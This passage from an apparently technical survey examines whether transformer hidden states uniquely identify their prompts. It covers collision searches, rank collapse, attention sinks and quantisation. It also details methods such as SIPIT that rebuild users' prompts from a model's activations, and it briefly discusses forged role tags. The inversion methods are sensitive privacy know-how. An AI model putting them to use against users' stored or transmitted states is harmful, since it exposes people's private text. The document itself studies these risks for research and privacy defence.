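Elsewhere the paper gives last-layer minimums of 1.274 for Llama and 1.136 for Mistral, so the exact values are uncertain, but all of them are far above the paper's collision threshold of one millionth. For Llama and Mistral, the closest pairs were pieces of Python code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

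The distances grow with depth, but von Strauss found that the state vectors also get longer, and that the distances stay roughly stable relative to the vectors' length. The growth therefore doesn't mean that deeper layers separate prompts better.

In a second test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and compared the results. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again without a collision. That number fits Gemma's vocabulary, but the same calculation gives about 13 billion for GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens.

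This test is large but fairly easy to pass, because the two prompts in each pair differ in their last token, whose own vector goes straight into the state being compared. Mixing has to preserve much more when the difference lies further back. A smaller experiment tested this with 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia, each followed by the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". Because the endings were identical, any difference between the final states had to come from the earlier text through attention. The most likely next word was always "dog", yet the smallest last-layer distance was 3.494 for Mistral, 6.227 for Llama and 18.913 for Phi-4-mini.

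von Strauss ran a separate search on up to 100,000 film reviews and web texts, using Llama 3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. He looked for states that were identical in every bit and found none in the models' normal 16-bit format. They appeared only when he rounded the states to 4 bits. As he notes, these samples are a tiny part of all possible prompts, so they support the theorem's picture without proving it for real computers.

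### What this means for role tags

Because of the causal mask, the state at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$, so it is the same as the last-token state of the prompt cut off after position $t$. The theorem applies to that shorter prompt too, and von Strauss's version applies to each layer. Therefore, in exact arithmetic, every hidden state almost surely identifies every token up to its own position, in order, including any role tags.

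Suppose the sentence "Delete the old files" appears under a system tag in one prompt and a tool tag in another, with the same text before the tag. From the tag onwards, every state in the first prompt differs from the matching state in the second. You could find which tag the sentence fell under by looking up a state in a complete table of prompts and their states, but such a table is impractical. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from its last state alone. A later section covers their method for rebuilding text from the states at all positions.

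For prompts that differ in a single tag, the conclusion does not need learned position vectors. Set one head's queries and keys to zero, so that it gives all $t$ positions equal weight. Its output is then the average of the value vectors, and replacing tag A with tag B changes that average by

$$\frac{v_A - v_B}{t}$$

The difference is non-zero whenever the two tags have different value vectors, which provides the one separating example the proof requires. In this example, the difference shrinks as the prompt gets longer, and the theorem sets no minimum size for it. None of the collision searches above compared prompts that differed only in a role tag, so they don't show how large the difference is in trained models.

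The theorem also applies to imitation system tags. A typed tag normally becomes ordinary tokens, so the states that follow it differ from those that follow a real tag. If the software mistakenly inserts the real special token instead, the model's internal states can't show that the tag was forged.

The states at positions before a tag cannot contain information about that tag, because they are the same whichever tag follows. If a chat format labelled a document only at its end, the states at the document's own tokens would therefore contain no information about the label.

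Nor can any state reveal more about the true author than the tokens do. Let $A$ be the author, $T$ the tokens up to some position and $S$ the hidden state there. The tokens determine the state, and by the theorem the state determines the tokens, so

$$I(A;S) = I(A;T)$$

A probe that guesses the author from the hidden state can therefore do no better than the best possible guess from the text alone.

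Because a model's internal state keeps all the input tokens, researchers can misjudge which information the model uses. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should answer "Juana". They trained a RevNet to translate a model's states into the steps of a simple algorithm for this task, then swapped the translated parts between runs and checked whether the answers changed as they would in the algorithm. The match was perfect even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. When they allowed only linear translations, the match came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Researchers who change a role tag inside a model therefore need a simple way of locating the tag, or their tool may create the effect they are looking for.

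## When do different prompts become too close to tell apart?

Two hidden states can differ and still be too close for a computer to tell apart. The injectivity theorem guarantees that different prompts almost surely give different states in exact arithmetic, but it sets no minimum distance between them. Language models often store their states in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.004 apart. If the corresponding numbers in two prompts' states all differ by less than the bf16 spacing, rounding can make the states identical. Even if the states stay distinct, the difference may have too little effect on later layers to change the output.

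### Averaging makes tokens alike

Attention pulls states together because it averages them. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and 2, and at each layer a token's new value is 0.7 times its own value plus 0.3 times the other's. After one layer the values are 1.3 and 1.7, and every layer multiplies the difference between them by 0.4. After ten layers the values are about 1.49995 and 1.50005. Reversing the order of the tokens would swap these two values. Rounded to three decimal places, both prompts give 1.500 and 1.500, which preserves the average but no longer shows which token came first.

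*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares the process to stirring dollops of paint, which first form swirls and then become a single colour. Researchers call this rank collapse in transformers, because when the states at all positions become identical, a matrix with those states as its rows has rank one.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that this happens very quickly in a network made only of attention layers. Let $r_L$ be the size of what remains of the state matrix after $L$ layers, once we subtract from every row the single row that best approximates them all. With $H$ heads in each layer,

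$$r_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\, r_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}$$

where $\beta$ limits the size of the weights and $d_{qk}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each layer roughly cubes the remaining difference. If $c$ is 1, a difference of 0.5 falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then less than 0.00000001.

This is much faster than in the two-token example, where the attention weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a real attention layer, the weights depend on the states, so as the states become alike, every position computes nearly the same weights and therefore nearly the same average. The bound guarantees collapse only when the weights and the initial differences are small, but Dong and colleagues observed it well outside that range.

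Real transformers add the output of attention to the old state through a residual, or skip, connection. In the two-token example, this makes the values after one layer 1 + 1.3 = 2.3 and 2 + 1.7 = 3.7. The difference grows from 1 to 1.4, but the sum doubles from 3 to 6. Relative to the part the tokens have in common, the difference shrinks by a factor of 0.7 per layer, to about 0.03 of its original size after ten layers. This relative size matters because bf16 rounds large numbers more coarsely than small ones. Here, bf16 can still represent the difference after it shrinks by a factor of 0.03, but not by a factor of 0.0001.

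Dong and colleagues explain the effect by counting the paths that information can take. At each layer, it can pass through one of the heads or skip the layer. One path skips every layer and carries the original states through unchanged, so some weights prevent collapse at any depth. Training may not find such weights, however, and Dong and colleagues did not determine how much difference a network with skip connections must keep. A simulation in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) is consistent with their account, since the rank stayed stable with skip connections and fell to one without them.

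MLPs can also slow the collapse by stretching small differences. Dong and colleagues thought that LayerNorm had no effect, but according to *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026), Wu and colleagues later showed that attention with LayerNorm can settle at any rank from one to full. Even with these components, tokens still tend to become more similar. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) calculates that in an untrained network causal attention makes tokens more similar at every layer, while the MLPs reduce the similarity only slightly. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports a partial collapse in GPT-2 Medium, where the states of many but not all tokens pointed in the same direction.

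### Prompts that differ by one repeated token

Rank collapse concerns different positions in the same prompt. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, instead compared the last-token states of two prompts, where the second is the first with its last token repeated. They proved that these states become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, and called this representational collapse.

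Suppose a prompt consists of a 0 followed by 50 ones, and an attention head gives every position equal weight. The average is 50/51, or 0.9804. Adding another 1 to the prompt makes the average 51/52, or 0.9808. In bf16 both round to 251/256, so this head's output can't be used to tell the two prompts apart.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the last token must be repeated, because the residual connection carries that token's own vector forward, and two different last tokens would keep the states apart. Second, the influence of position on the attention scores must fade to zero with distance. Barbero and colleagues show why with two alternating lists of scores (1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), whose attention weights never converge, however long the lists become. Many current models use rotary encoding, which marks position by rotating the queries and keys. Barbero and colleagues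 acknowledge that its influence does not always fade, but in their simulations of a single untrained layer, the states converged both with rotary encoding and with the alternatives they tried.

They also measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked it to count the ones in two sequences, one of which had an extra 1. At a length of about 50, the difference between the final states was close to the limit of the machine's precision. With random digits in place of the ones, the difference shrank more slowly. In a similar copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama and Mistral fit this pattern, since they were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

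A related bound covers other differences near the end of a prompt. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) shows that if two prompts begin with the same long text and have different endings that finish with the same token, the distance between their final states is at most a constant divided by the length of the shared text. This includes two prompts that share a long conversation and then give the same short message under different role tags. The constant can be large because an attention head can focus on one token, but focusing gets harder as the prompt grows. A score of 6.9 gives one token 99% of the weight in an 11-token prompt but only 9% in a 10,000-token prompt, where reaching 99% would take a score of 13.8.

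### Copying and counting errors

Barbero and colleagues linked these results to mistakes by Gemini 1.5, a leading model in 2024. They gave it a long run of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. It began to answer "one" when the sequence reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. A hint that the answer was not necessarily a 1 also helped significantly, so the model could still find the zero in at least some of the prompts it had got wrong.

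Gemini also made large errors when counting ones, and often answered 100 when the sequence length was about 100 or more. Rounding is one possible cause. Another is that attention weights add up to one, so an average reflects the proportion of ones and not their number. For example, without position information or a causal mask, a transformer would compute exactly the same state for every one in "10" and "1100", and likewise for every zero.

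The evidence for a link is indirect, because Barbero and colleagues measured hidden states in Gemma but not in Gemini. Both models are several generations old, so the errors are not evidence that current models fail at these tasks. Designs have also changed. For example, Gemma 2 restricts attention in some layers to a window of recent tokens, which limits how many tokens each average includes.

### Why early tokens have an advantage

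Another way to study mixing is to ask how much the final state changes when one input token's vector changes slightly. If it barely changes, the network has squeezed that token's information into a small part of the state, which researchers call over-squashing. For the token at position $i$ and the final state $y_n$, Barbero and colleagues derive a bound of the form

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{\text{paths } i \to n} \bar{\alpha}^{(1)} \bar{\alpha}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(L)}$$

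Each path moves from position $i$ to position $n$ in $L$ steps, one per layer. At each step, $\bar{\alpha}$ is the rescaled attention weight, plus one if the path stays at the same position.

The causal mask stops paths from going backwards, so earlier tokens have more paths to the last position. With five tokens and three layers, the first token has 15 such paths and the last token has only one. In an extreme case, the first token dominates completely. Suppose the second token's state moves halfway towards the first token's state at every layer. The first token's state stays fixed because it cannot receive anything from the second. After ten layers, the second token's original state makes up only 1/1,024 of its current state.

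Barbero and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why models retrieve information more reliably from the beginning of a prompt than from the middle. Information near the end is also easier to retrieve, probably because models learn in training that recent tokens matter most. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token also changes them. It is only an upper limit, so a token with many paths may still have little effect.

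### Attention sinks as a brake

Trained models seem to limit their own mixing. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, usually a special token that marks the start of the text. This token is called an attention sink, and its value vector tends to be small, so a head that attends mostly to it adds almost nothing to the state.

In the two-token example with a residual connection, suppose 90% of the attention goes to a sink whose value is zero, and the remaining 10% splits 7 to 3 as before. Each layer then multiplies the difference by 1.04 and the sum by 1.10. After ten layers, the difference relative to the sum is 57% of its initial value, compared with 3% without the sink.

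In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn sinks for this reason. They changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change affected other positions much more without the start token. Sinks were also more common in larger models. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. When the researchers trained small models on the same amount of text, those that saw only 128 tokens at a time formed almost no sinks, while those that saw longer passages formed many.

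A sink therefore helps each position keep its own token distinct, but it also makes the last state less sensitive to changes elsewhere in the prompt. The last state can identify the whole prompt only if some heads still bring in information from earlier positions. A model can do both. For example, one head in Gemma acts when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token.

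The evidence that sinks exist to prevent over-mixing is suggestive. Removing the start token from a small model's input nearly eliminated the sinks and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. However, the model had never seen text without that token in training, which could account for much of the increase. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) points out that residual connections and the value weights can counteract mixing even when attention is uniform. Heads can also avoid mixing by having each position attend to itself, which is common in trained models. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) offers a different explanation, that some tasks require a sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that different architectures produce sinks by different mechanisms.

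### How many prompts fit in one state

However well a model controls its mixing, a state of fixed size can distinguish only so many prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 65,536 bits. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one token takes about 17 bits, and

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 16}{\log_2 128{,}000} \approx 3{,}860$$

Beyond about 3,860 tokens, some prompts must therefore share a last-token state, whatever the weights are.

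Most of the prompts in this count are random strings of tokens that nobody would write. Real text is much more predictable and needs fewer bits per token, so the limit for realistic prompts is higher. But a trained model uses only a small part of the available bit patterns, which lowers the limit.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) adjusted an input vector until a model could reproduce a given text from it. This worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, so one vector can hold a long passage, but ordinary processing doesn't pack text so efficiently. In *Rep2Text* (2025), word overlap between the original text and the text recovered from one last-token state fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64.

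The states at all positions together escape the limit, because every new token adds 17 bits to the prompt and another 65,536 bits of state. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a similar count. If a computer can distinguish numbers only to a precision of $\varepsilon$ and the vectors have a maximum length $r$, a prompt of $m$ vectors with $d$ numbers each can lead to at most

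$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

different outputs. The exponent grows with $m$, so capacity in bits rises in proportion to the number of positions. Each position also has an easier task than the last state does, since it only has to distinguish its own token once the earlier tokens are known.

Very long prompts raise a separate problem. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) warns that at around a million tokens, even 32-bit numbers can be too coarse to represent the angles that rotary encoding uses for position.

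### Measuring the distance between prompts

Counting shows that some prompts must collide, but not how close the states of real prompts come. von Strauss measured this with two quantities. The first, the separation margin, is the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in a collection. No two states can meet if errors move each one by less than half the margin, but errors of half the margin or more could make the closest pair meet. Since a single unusual pair can determine the margin, he also reports the 1st percentile of the distances between each prompt's state and its nearest neighbour.

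The co-Lipschitz constant measures how far apart two prompts' states are for each token that differs. If two prompts differ at 400 positions and their states are 8 apart, the ratio is 0.02. He again takes the 1st percentile of these ratios, this time over 50,000 sampled pairs.

Measured relative to the length of the state vectors, the co-Lipschitz constant stayed roughly level with depth, as the margin did. In a small GPT-2 model that he trained from scratch, both also stayed level throughout training. The relative margin in that model was about 0.2, so even the most crowded prompts were typically about a fifth of a vector's length from their nearest neighbour. In Llama 3.1 8B at normal precision, some pairs came within 0.01 of each other in the early layers, but none did from the middle of the network on.

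The effect of prompt length is less clear. As prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, the relative margin changed little, but the co-Lipschitz constant, which measures the distance between states per differing token, fell, especially in the larger models. Von Strauss concludes that models separate long prompts slightly less well for a given number of changed tokens. But he compared unrelated film reviews and web texts, which differ at almost every position. Doubling their length roughly doubles the number of differing tokens, so the constant would roughly halve even if the distance between the states stayed the same.

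A better test would change a single token, such as a role tag, in prompts of increasing length. *TIDE* (2026) comes closer to this by comparing sentences that differ in one token. In a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, the states for certain pairs of tokens stayed close together until the last few layers. *TIDE* attributes this to poorly trained token vectors. A new role tag that a developer adds with little further training could have the same problem.

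### Rounding the states and rounding the weights

Companies often run models with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers to save memory, a practice called quantisation. Two experiments with 4-bit numbers rounded different things and got different results on whether prompts collide. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found 1,713 colliding pairs. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights and found no collisions in any model they tested.

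von Strauss ran the model normally, saved its states and then rounded the saved copies. For each layer he used evenly spaced levels that covered the largest number in any state, so a single outlier could make the spacing very coarse. If the largest number is 75, the 4-bit levels are 10 apart, and every number between −5 and 5 becomes zero. The 8-bit levels are about 0.6 apart, and at 8 bits he found no collisions.

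His half-margin rule helps explain where collisions appear. Rounding always keeps all states distinct if the spacing is smaller than the margin divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $\sqrt{d}$ is 64 for this model. He estimates that the 8-bit spacing met this condition at every layer, while the 4-bit spacing failed it in the deeper layers, where the collisions occurred. The model never used the rounded copies, so these collisions did not affect its output. They also don't show what would happen in a model that passes 4-bit states from layer to layer, or with a rounding method that handles outliers better.

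When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights, the model still calculated its states with more precise numbers. The smallest distances between last-layer states were:

| Model | 32-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

The paper states that quantisation more than doubles the minimum distance. This is true for all three models at 8 bits, but only for Phi-4-mini at 4 bits. The increase does not necessarily mean better separation, because the state vectors may also have become longer. Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts exactly from the states of models with 4-bit weights.

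The toy language shows why rounding states differs from rounding weights. Rounding its states to whole numbers merged "2 then 1" with "1 then 2". If we instead round its weight of 0.3 to the nearest half, we get 0.5, and all nine pairs of tokens still have different states. But rounding the weight can also cause collisions. To the nearest quarter, 0.3 becomes 0.25, and then "5 then 1" and "1 then 2" both give 2.25. The injectivity theorem cannot rule out such collisions, because it applies only to weights that can take any value in a continuous range. For models with 4-bit weights, the evidence against collisions therefore comes only from searches like this one.

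## Can the original text be reconstructed from activations?

Someone who obtains a model's hidden states can often recover the exact prompt that produced them. The injectivity theorem implies that this is possible in principle but doesn't provide a practical method. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to try. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore designed SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates), an algorithm that recovers a prompt one token at a time. It requires a copy of the model and the hidden states at every position in one layer.

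### Recovering one token at a time

The toy language has three tokens, worth 1, 2 and 5, and each state equals the current token's value plus 0.3 times the previous one's. Suppose an attacker obtains the states 2, 5.6 and 2.5. At each position, the attacker calculates the state that each possible token would give and looks for a match:

| Position | Tokens already known | State for 1 | State for 2 | State for 5 | Observed state | Recovered token |
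|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Third | 2, 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The prompt is "2, 5, 1". Finding it takes at most nine trials, although there are 27 possible prompts.

The same search works on a transformer because the causal mask leaves only one unknown token at each position once the earlier tokens are known. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|\mathcal{V}|$ tokens, SIPIT needs at most $T \times |\mathcal{V}|$ trials, or about a million for a 20-token prompt in GPT-2. Each trial takes longer as the prompt grows, so the running time grows faster than the number of trials.

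The observed states can also contain small errors. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the states that any two tokens would produce after the correct earlier tokens. SIPIT still finds the right token if the error $e_t$ at each position satisfies

$$\lVert e_t \rVert < \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

At the third position of the toy example, the possible states are 2.5, 3.5 and 6.5, so $\Delta$ is 1. If the true state is 2.5, an observed value of 2.9 still gives the right token, but 3.1 is closer to 3.5 and gives the wrong one. This condition covers only prompts that differ in their last token, and that token's own vector helps to keep the states apart.

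Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens. One in ten prompts consisted of random tokens, which knowledge of English could not help anyone guess. SIPIT recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every token, but took about 65 minutes per prompt.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran SIPIT on larger models with 4-bit weights, using 50 prompts of ten tokens. It recovered all of them, in an average of 112 seconds for Mistral-7B and 549 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, and tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token for both models. They present this as a test of robustness to noise, but the search seems to have used the same 4-bit models that produced the states, so there would have been little error to tolerate.

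For prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, the search took only slightly longer at the last layer than at the first. Each trial at a deep layer requires more computation, but the search probably needs fewer trials there.

Role tags are tokens too, so the same search should recover them and reveal the tagged source of every piece of text, although the experiments did not test tags separately. A successful search shows only that the information is recoverable. SIPIT runs the model many times to identify each token, which the model cannot do while it reads a prompt.

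### Errors that come from the search

SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try. It replaces the unknown token with an adjustable vector and calculates how to change that vector to bring the model's state closer to the observed one. At every step, it tests the real token nearest the vector. If that token does not match, SIPIT rules it out and continues.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a different procedure on GPT-2's last layer. They adjusted the vector for up to 1,000 steps before testing any tokens, then tested up to 2,000 of the nearest ones. This recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Raising the limits to 2,000 steps and 10,000 tokens increased recovery to 97.5%.

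They credit the wider choice of candidates, but the extra steps also helped. In a separate test with 2,000 steps and the original 2,000 candidates, the figure was about 84%. If the samples were comparable, the extra steps account for roughly half the improvement.

The remaining errors do not mean that information was missing, because the released SIPIT code recovered everything on the same 100 prompts. Their own method recovered 73% with the first settings and 96% with the second. SIPIT was also faster, taking 0.65 seconds per token compared with 17.8 and 30.6 for their method.

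Many of Słowikowski and Majewski's errors involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. They explain that the vectors of these tokens are close together, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong token. Of 542 errors, 417 involved tokens that begin with a space. But most words in GPT-2's vocabulary begin with a space, and common words make up much of any text, so these counts don't show the error rate for each kind of token. If the explanation is right, names, numbers and passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary words.

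An attacker can also tell when this method has failed. The model reproduces the observed state almost perfectly after a correct token, but after a wrong one the mismatch jumps and keeps growing at later positions. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger in failed recoveries than in successful ones.

### Larger models, deep layers and long prompts

People who cannot run a large model themselves often pay a company to run it. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) studied whether that company could recover a customer's prompt from the hidden states if it also had the model's weights. An earlier version, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), gives detailed results.

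Their attack also recovers one token at a time, but it uses a language model to try the most likely next tokens first. On average, it tries only about 100 candidates per token, so a 50-token prompt takes around two minutes instead of many hours. Because two computers can round the same calculation differently, the attack accepts the first candidate whose state is close enough to the observed one.

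Thomas and colleagues tried to reconstruct 1,000 web texts, cut to at most 50 tokens, from activations at six layers of two models. They recovered every text from Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.1 8B, they recovered every text up to layer 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. Smaller tests with more than 200 tokens gave similar results. Some failures involved accidental repetitions such as "price price", where the attack accepted a more likely word before it reached the right one. Trying the whole vocabulary would avoid these failures.

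Some privacy schemes shuffle the states before sharing them. Thomas and colleagues shuffled both the order of the positions and the numbers inside each vector, and still recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of texts exactly. Shuffling the positions does not hide the word order, because only the first token's state matches the state from a one-token prompt. Once that token is known, only the second token's state matches the final state from a two-token prompt that begins with it. To handle the shuffled numbers, they sorted the numbers within each vector before comparing vectors.

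In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) studied much longer prompts and attackers who lack the weights. (This is a different Dong from the one who proved rank collapse.) Their attacks with the weights adjust vectors for all positions together, rather than token by token, until the model produces the observed states, then choose the nearest token at each position. This becomes unstable in deep layers because the gradients grow, reaching about $10^{12}$ at layer 8. For those layers, they therefore build each unknown vector from about 4,000 fixed vectors and limit how much of each can be used.

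On 479 short prompts to the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the best attack recovered 53% exactly at layer 2, 48% at layer 8, 32% at layer 16, 27% at layer 24 and 4% at the last layer. The decline probably reflects the difficulty of the search rather than erasure of the text, because SIPIT recovered every prompt from GPT-2's last layer, and Thomas and colleagues recovered nearly every text from layer 26 of Llama 3.1. However, these results come from different models.

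For long prompts to Llama 3 8B, Dong and colleagues recovered most of the text but never all of it. For a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, the recovered text had an F1 score of 87 out of 100. This score measures overlap with the original tokens and penalises both missing and extra ones. In another example, the attack produced "boyfriend" instead of "friend" because the two tokens have similar vectors. A larger model was no safer on mental health prompts, where the score was 88 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 79 for an 8-billion-parameter one with the same settings. The attack did better on Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, where it recovered up to 64% of long prompts exactly in one coding collection and up to 50% in another.

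Without the weights, an attacker can still submit texts to the model and record their states. Dong and colleagues trained a separate model on such pairs to translate states back into text. It recovered 61% of short prompts exactly when they resembled its training data, 13% of a more varied set averaging 89 tokens, and none from a set averaging 177 tokens. All these attacks use the states at every position:

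| Attack | Needs the weights | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | Yes | 100% of 20-token prompts (GPT-2 Small) |
| Thomas and colleagues | Yes | 99.7–100% of texts up to 50 tokens (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1) |
| Dong and colleagues, adjusting vectors | Yes | 4–53% of short prompts, depending on the layer (Llama 2) |
| Dong and colleagues, trained translator | No | 61% of short prompts similar to its training data (Llama 3.1) |

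### The case that transformers lose their input

Badger (2024), in *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*, concluded the opposite, that attention loses most of the information in the input. Badger started with a random vector at each position, adjusted the vectors over 500 steps of gradient descent to bring the last layer's states closer to those of the true text, and then converted them back into tokens. For small transformers trained on simple children's stories, few if any of the tokens were right.

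Badger compared these transformers with "masked mixers", which replace attention with a fixed set of learned weights between positions. The same procedure recovered the input to untrained mixers almost perfectly, and recovery stayed accurate for larger mixers after training. Badger's explanation is that attention focuses on some tokens at the expense of others, so those others could change without affecting the output. In exact arithmetic, however, softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero, and the residual stream carries each position's own token forward.

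The poor reconstructions could mean that the information is missing or that gradient descent failed to find it. Two other experiments support the second explanation. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered no prompts from GPT-2 with an existing gradient-based method, although trying tokens one by one recovered every prompt from the same kind of states. In Dong and colleagues' tests at layer 2 of Llama 2, an older gradient method recovered no tokens, while their own attack recovered 53% of prompts exactly.

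Gradient descent can settle on vectors that match no token, and an error at one position can affect the search at others. SIPIT avoids both problems by testing real tokens and confirming each one before moving to the next. Running SIPIT on Badger's models would be a more direct test.

Badger's other results suggest that transformers keep information in a form that is harder to extract. In one test, a network had to compress a text into its last token's final state so that a second network could rebuild the text. Masked mixers learned this far better than transformers. In another, a model had to match a query to the right mathematical text among about 8,000. The masked mixer succeeded 70.6% of the time and the transformer 50.4%. These tests measure usable information, so they don't rule out exact recovery by a compute-intensive search.

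### Starting from a single state

Recovering a prompt from its last state alone is much harder than recovering it from the states at every position, which let the search confirm each token before moving to the next. An attacker who has only the last state can't confirm a partly correct guess, so they may have to get the whole prompt right before the state matches.

Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient exact recovery from a single state for future work, and the problem appears to remain open. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) mistakenly describes SIPIT as working from the last state.

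Researchers have had more success in recovering the general meaning. *Rep2Text* trains a small network to turn one state into several vectors, which a second language model uses to write out the text. For 16-token Wikipedia passages, the results were:

| Source of the state | Overlap of single words | Overlap of word pairs | Match in topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
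| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.86 |

All scores run from 0 to 1, and another language model judged the topics. The reconstructions usually had the right subject but lost much of the wording. Using a larger model to write the reconstructions did not help. From the same layer of Mistral, a 72-billion-parameter model reached a word overlap of 0.51, and a 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.52.

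A single state may also reflect some words much more strongly than others. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) compared states for 50 words, each placed in 17 sentence templates, using a measure where 1 means that two states point in the same direction. The average was 0.82 for the same word in different templates, 0.71 for different words in the same template, and 0.60 when both differed.

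Attackers have an easier task if they can list the likely prompts. They can run each prompt through the model and check which one produces a last state closest to the one they observed. A single state can therefore confirm a good guess even when nobody can reconstruct the text from scratch.

### Starting from the model's output

Many users see only a model's output. A proof sketch by Hu and colleagues indicates that the full list of next-token probabilities almost surely identifies the prompt, but in practice recovery is approximate. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, Morris and colleagues trained a model in 2023 to turn next-token probabilities back into text. In 2025, Nazir and colleagues recovered more prompts exactly by using the probabilities from a series of steps, but their method still does not guarantee exact recovery.

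Dong and colleagues compared two earlier attacks of this kind on their 479 short prompts. One used the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens and recovered 25% of the prompts exactly, while the other used only the generated text and recovered 16%. The attack on Llama 2's last hidden layer recovered only 4%, even though the hidden states determine the output and so contain at least as much information. This is further evidence that the low figure came from a poor search.

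Even a few scores can reveal more than the answer. When Fedzechkina and colleagues asked questions about images, the scores for "Yes" and "No" mostly reflected things that affected the answer, such as visual noise. When they included more of the highest scores, simple probes could also predict details that were not in the question, such as a sphere's size and material when the question gave only its colour. These probes identified properties from a fixed list and did not reconstruct the image.

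*PTP* (2026) works from the response text alone. It trains a model on reversed text, so that the model can read a response from end to start and then write the prompt backwards. An attacker can then give the reconstructed prompt to the original model and check whether it produces a similar response. A match does not confirm the original wording, because many prompts can lead to the same response.

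### Privacy of stored and transmitted states

Hidden states often leave the computer that calculated them. A phone may run a model's first layers and send the states to a server, which runs the rest. Companies also store states to avoid repeating calculations, and may share them with auditors who look for errors or misuse.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data protection rules should treat such states like the user's own text. They discuss an opinion from Hamburg's data protection authority that a language model's weights do not count as personal data. As they point out, the opinion concerns training data, not the states a model computes from a user's prompt.

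Sending states from deeper layers offers only partial protection. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) found early layers more exposed than later ones, but two of its three attacks reached more than 90% accuracy. An attacker may not need to reconstruct the text. In *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared transmitted states directly with a list of possible personal attributes and picked the right one up to 99.7% of the time.

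Another defence is to add random noise to the states. Bell tested this on the last token's state alone, against an attacker who tries to pick the right prompt from a list. None of the 1,536 noise settings gave both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness.

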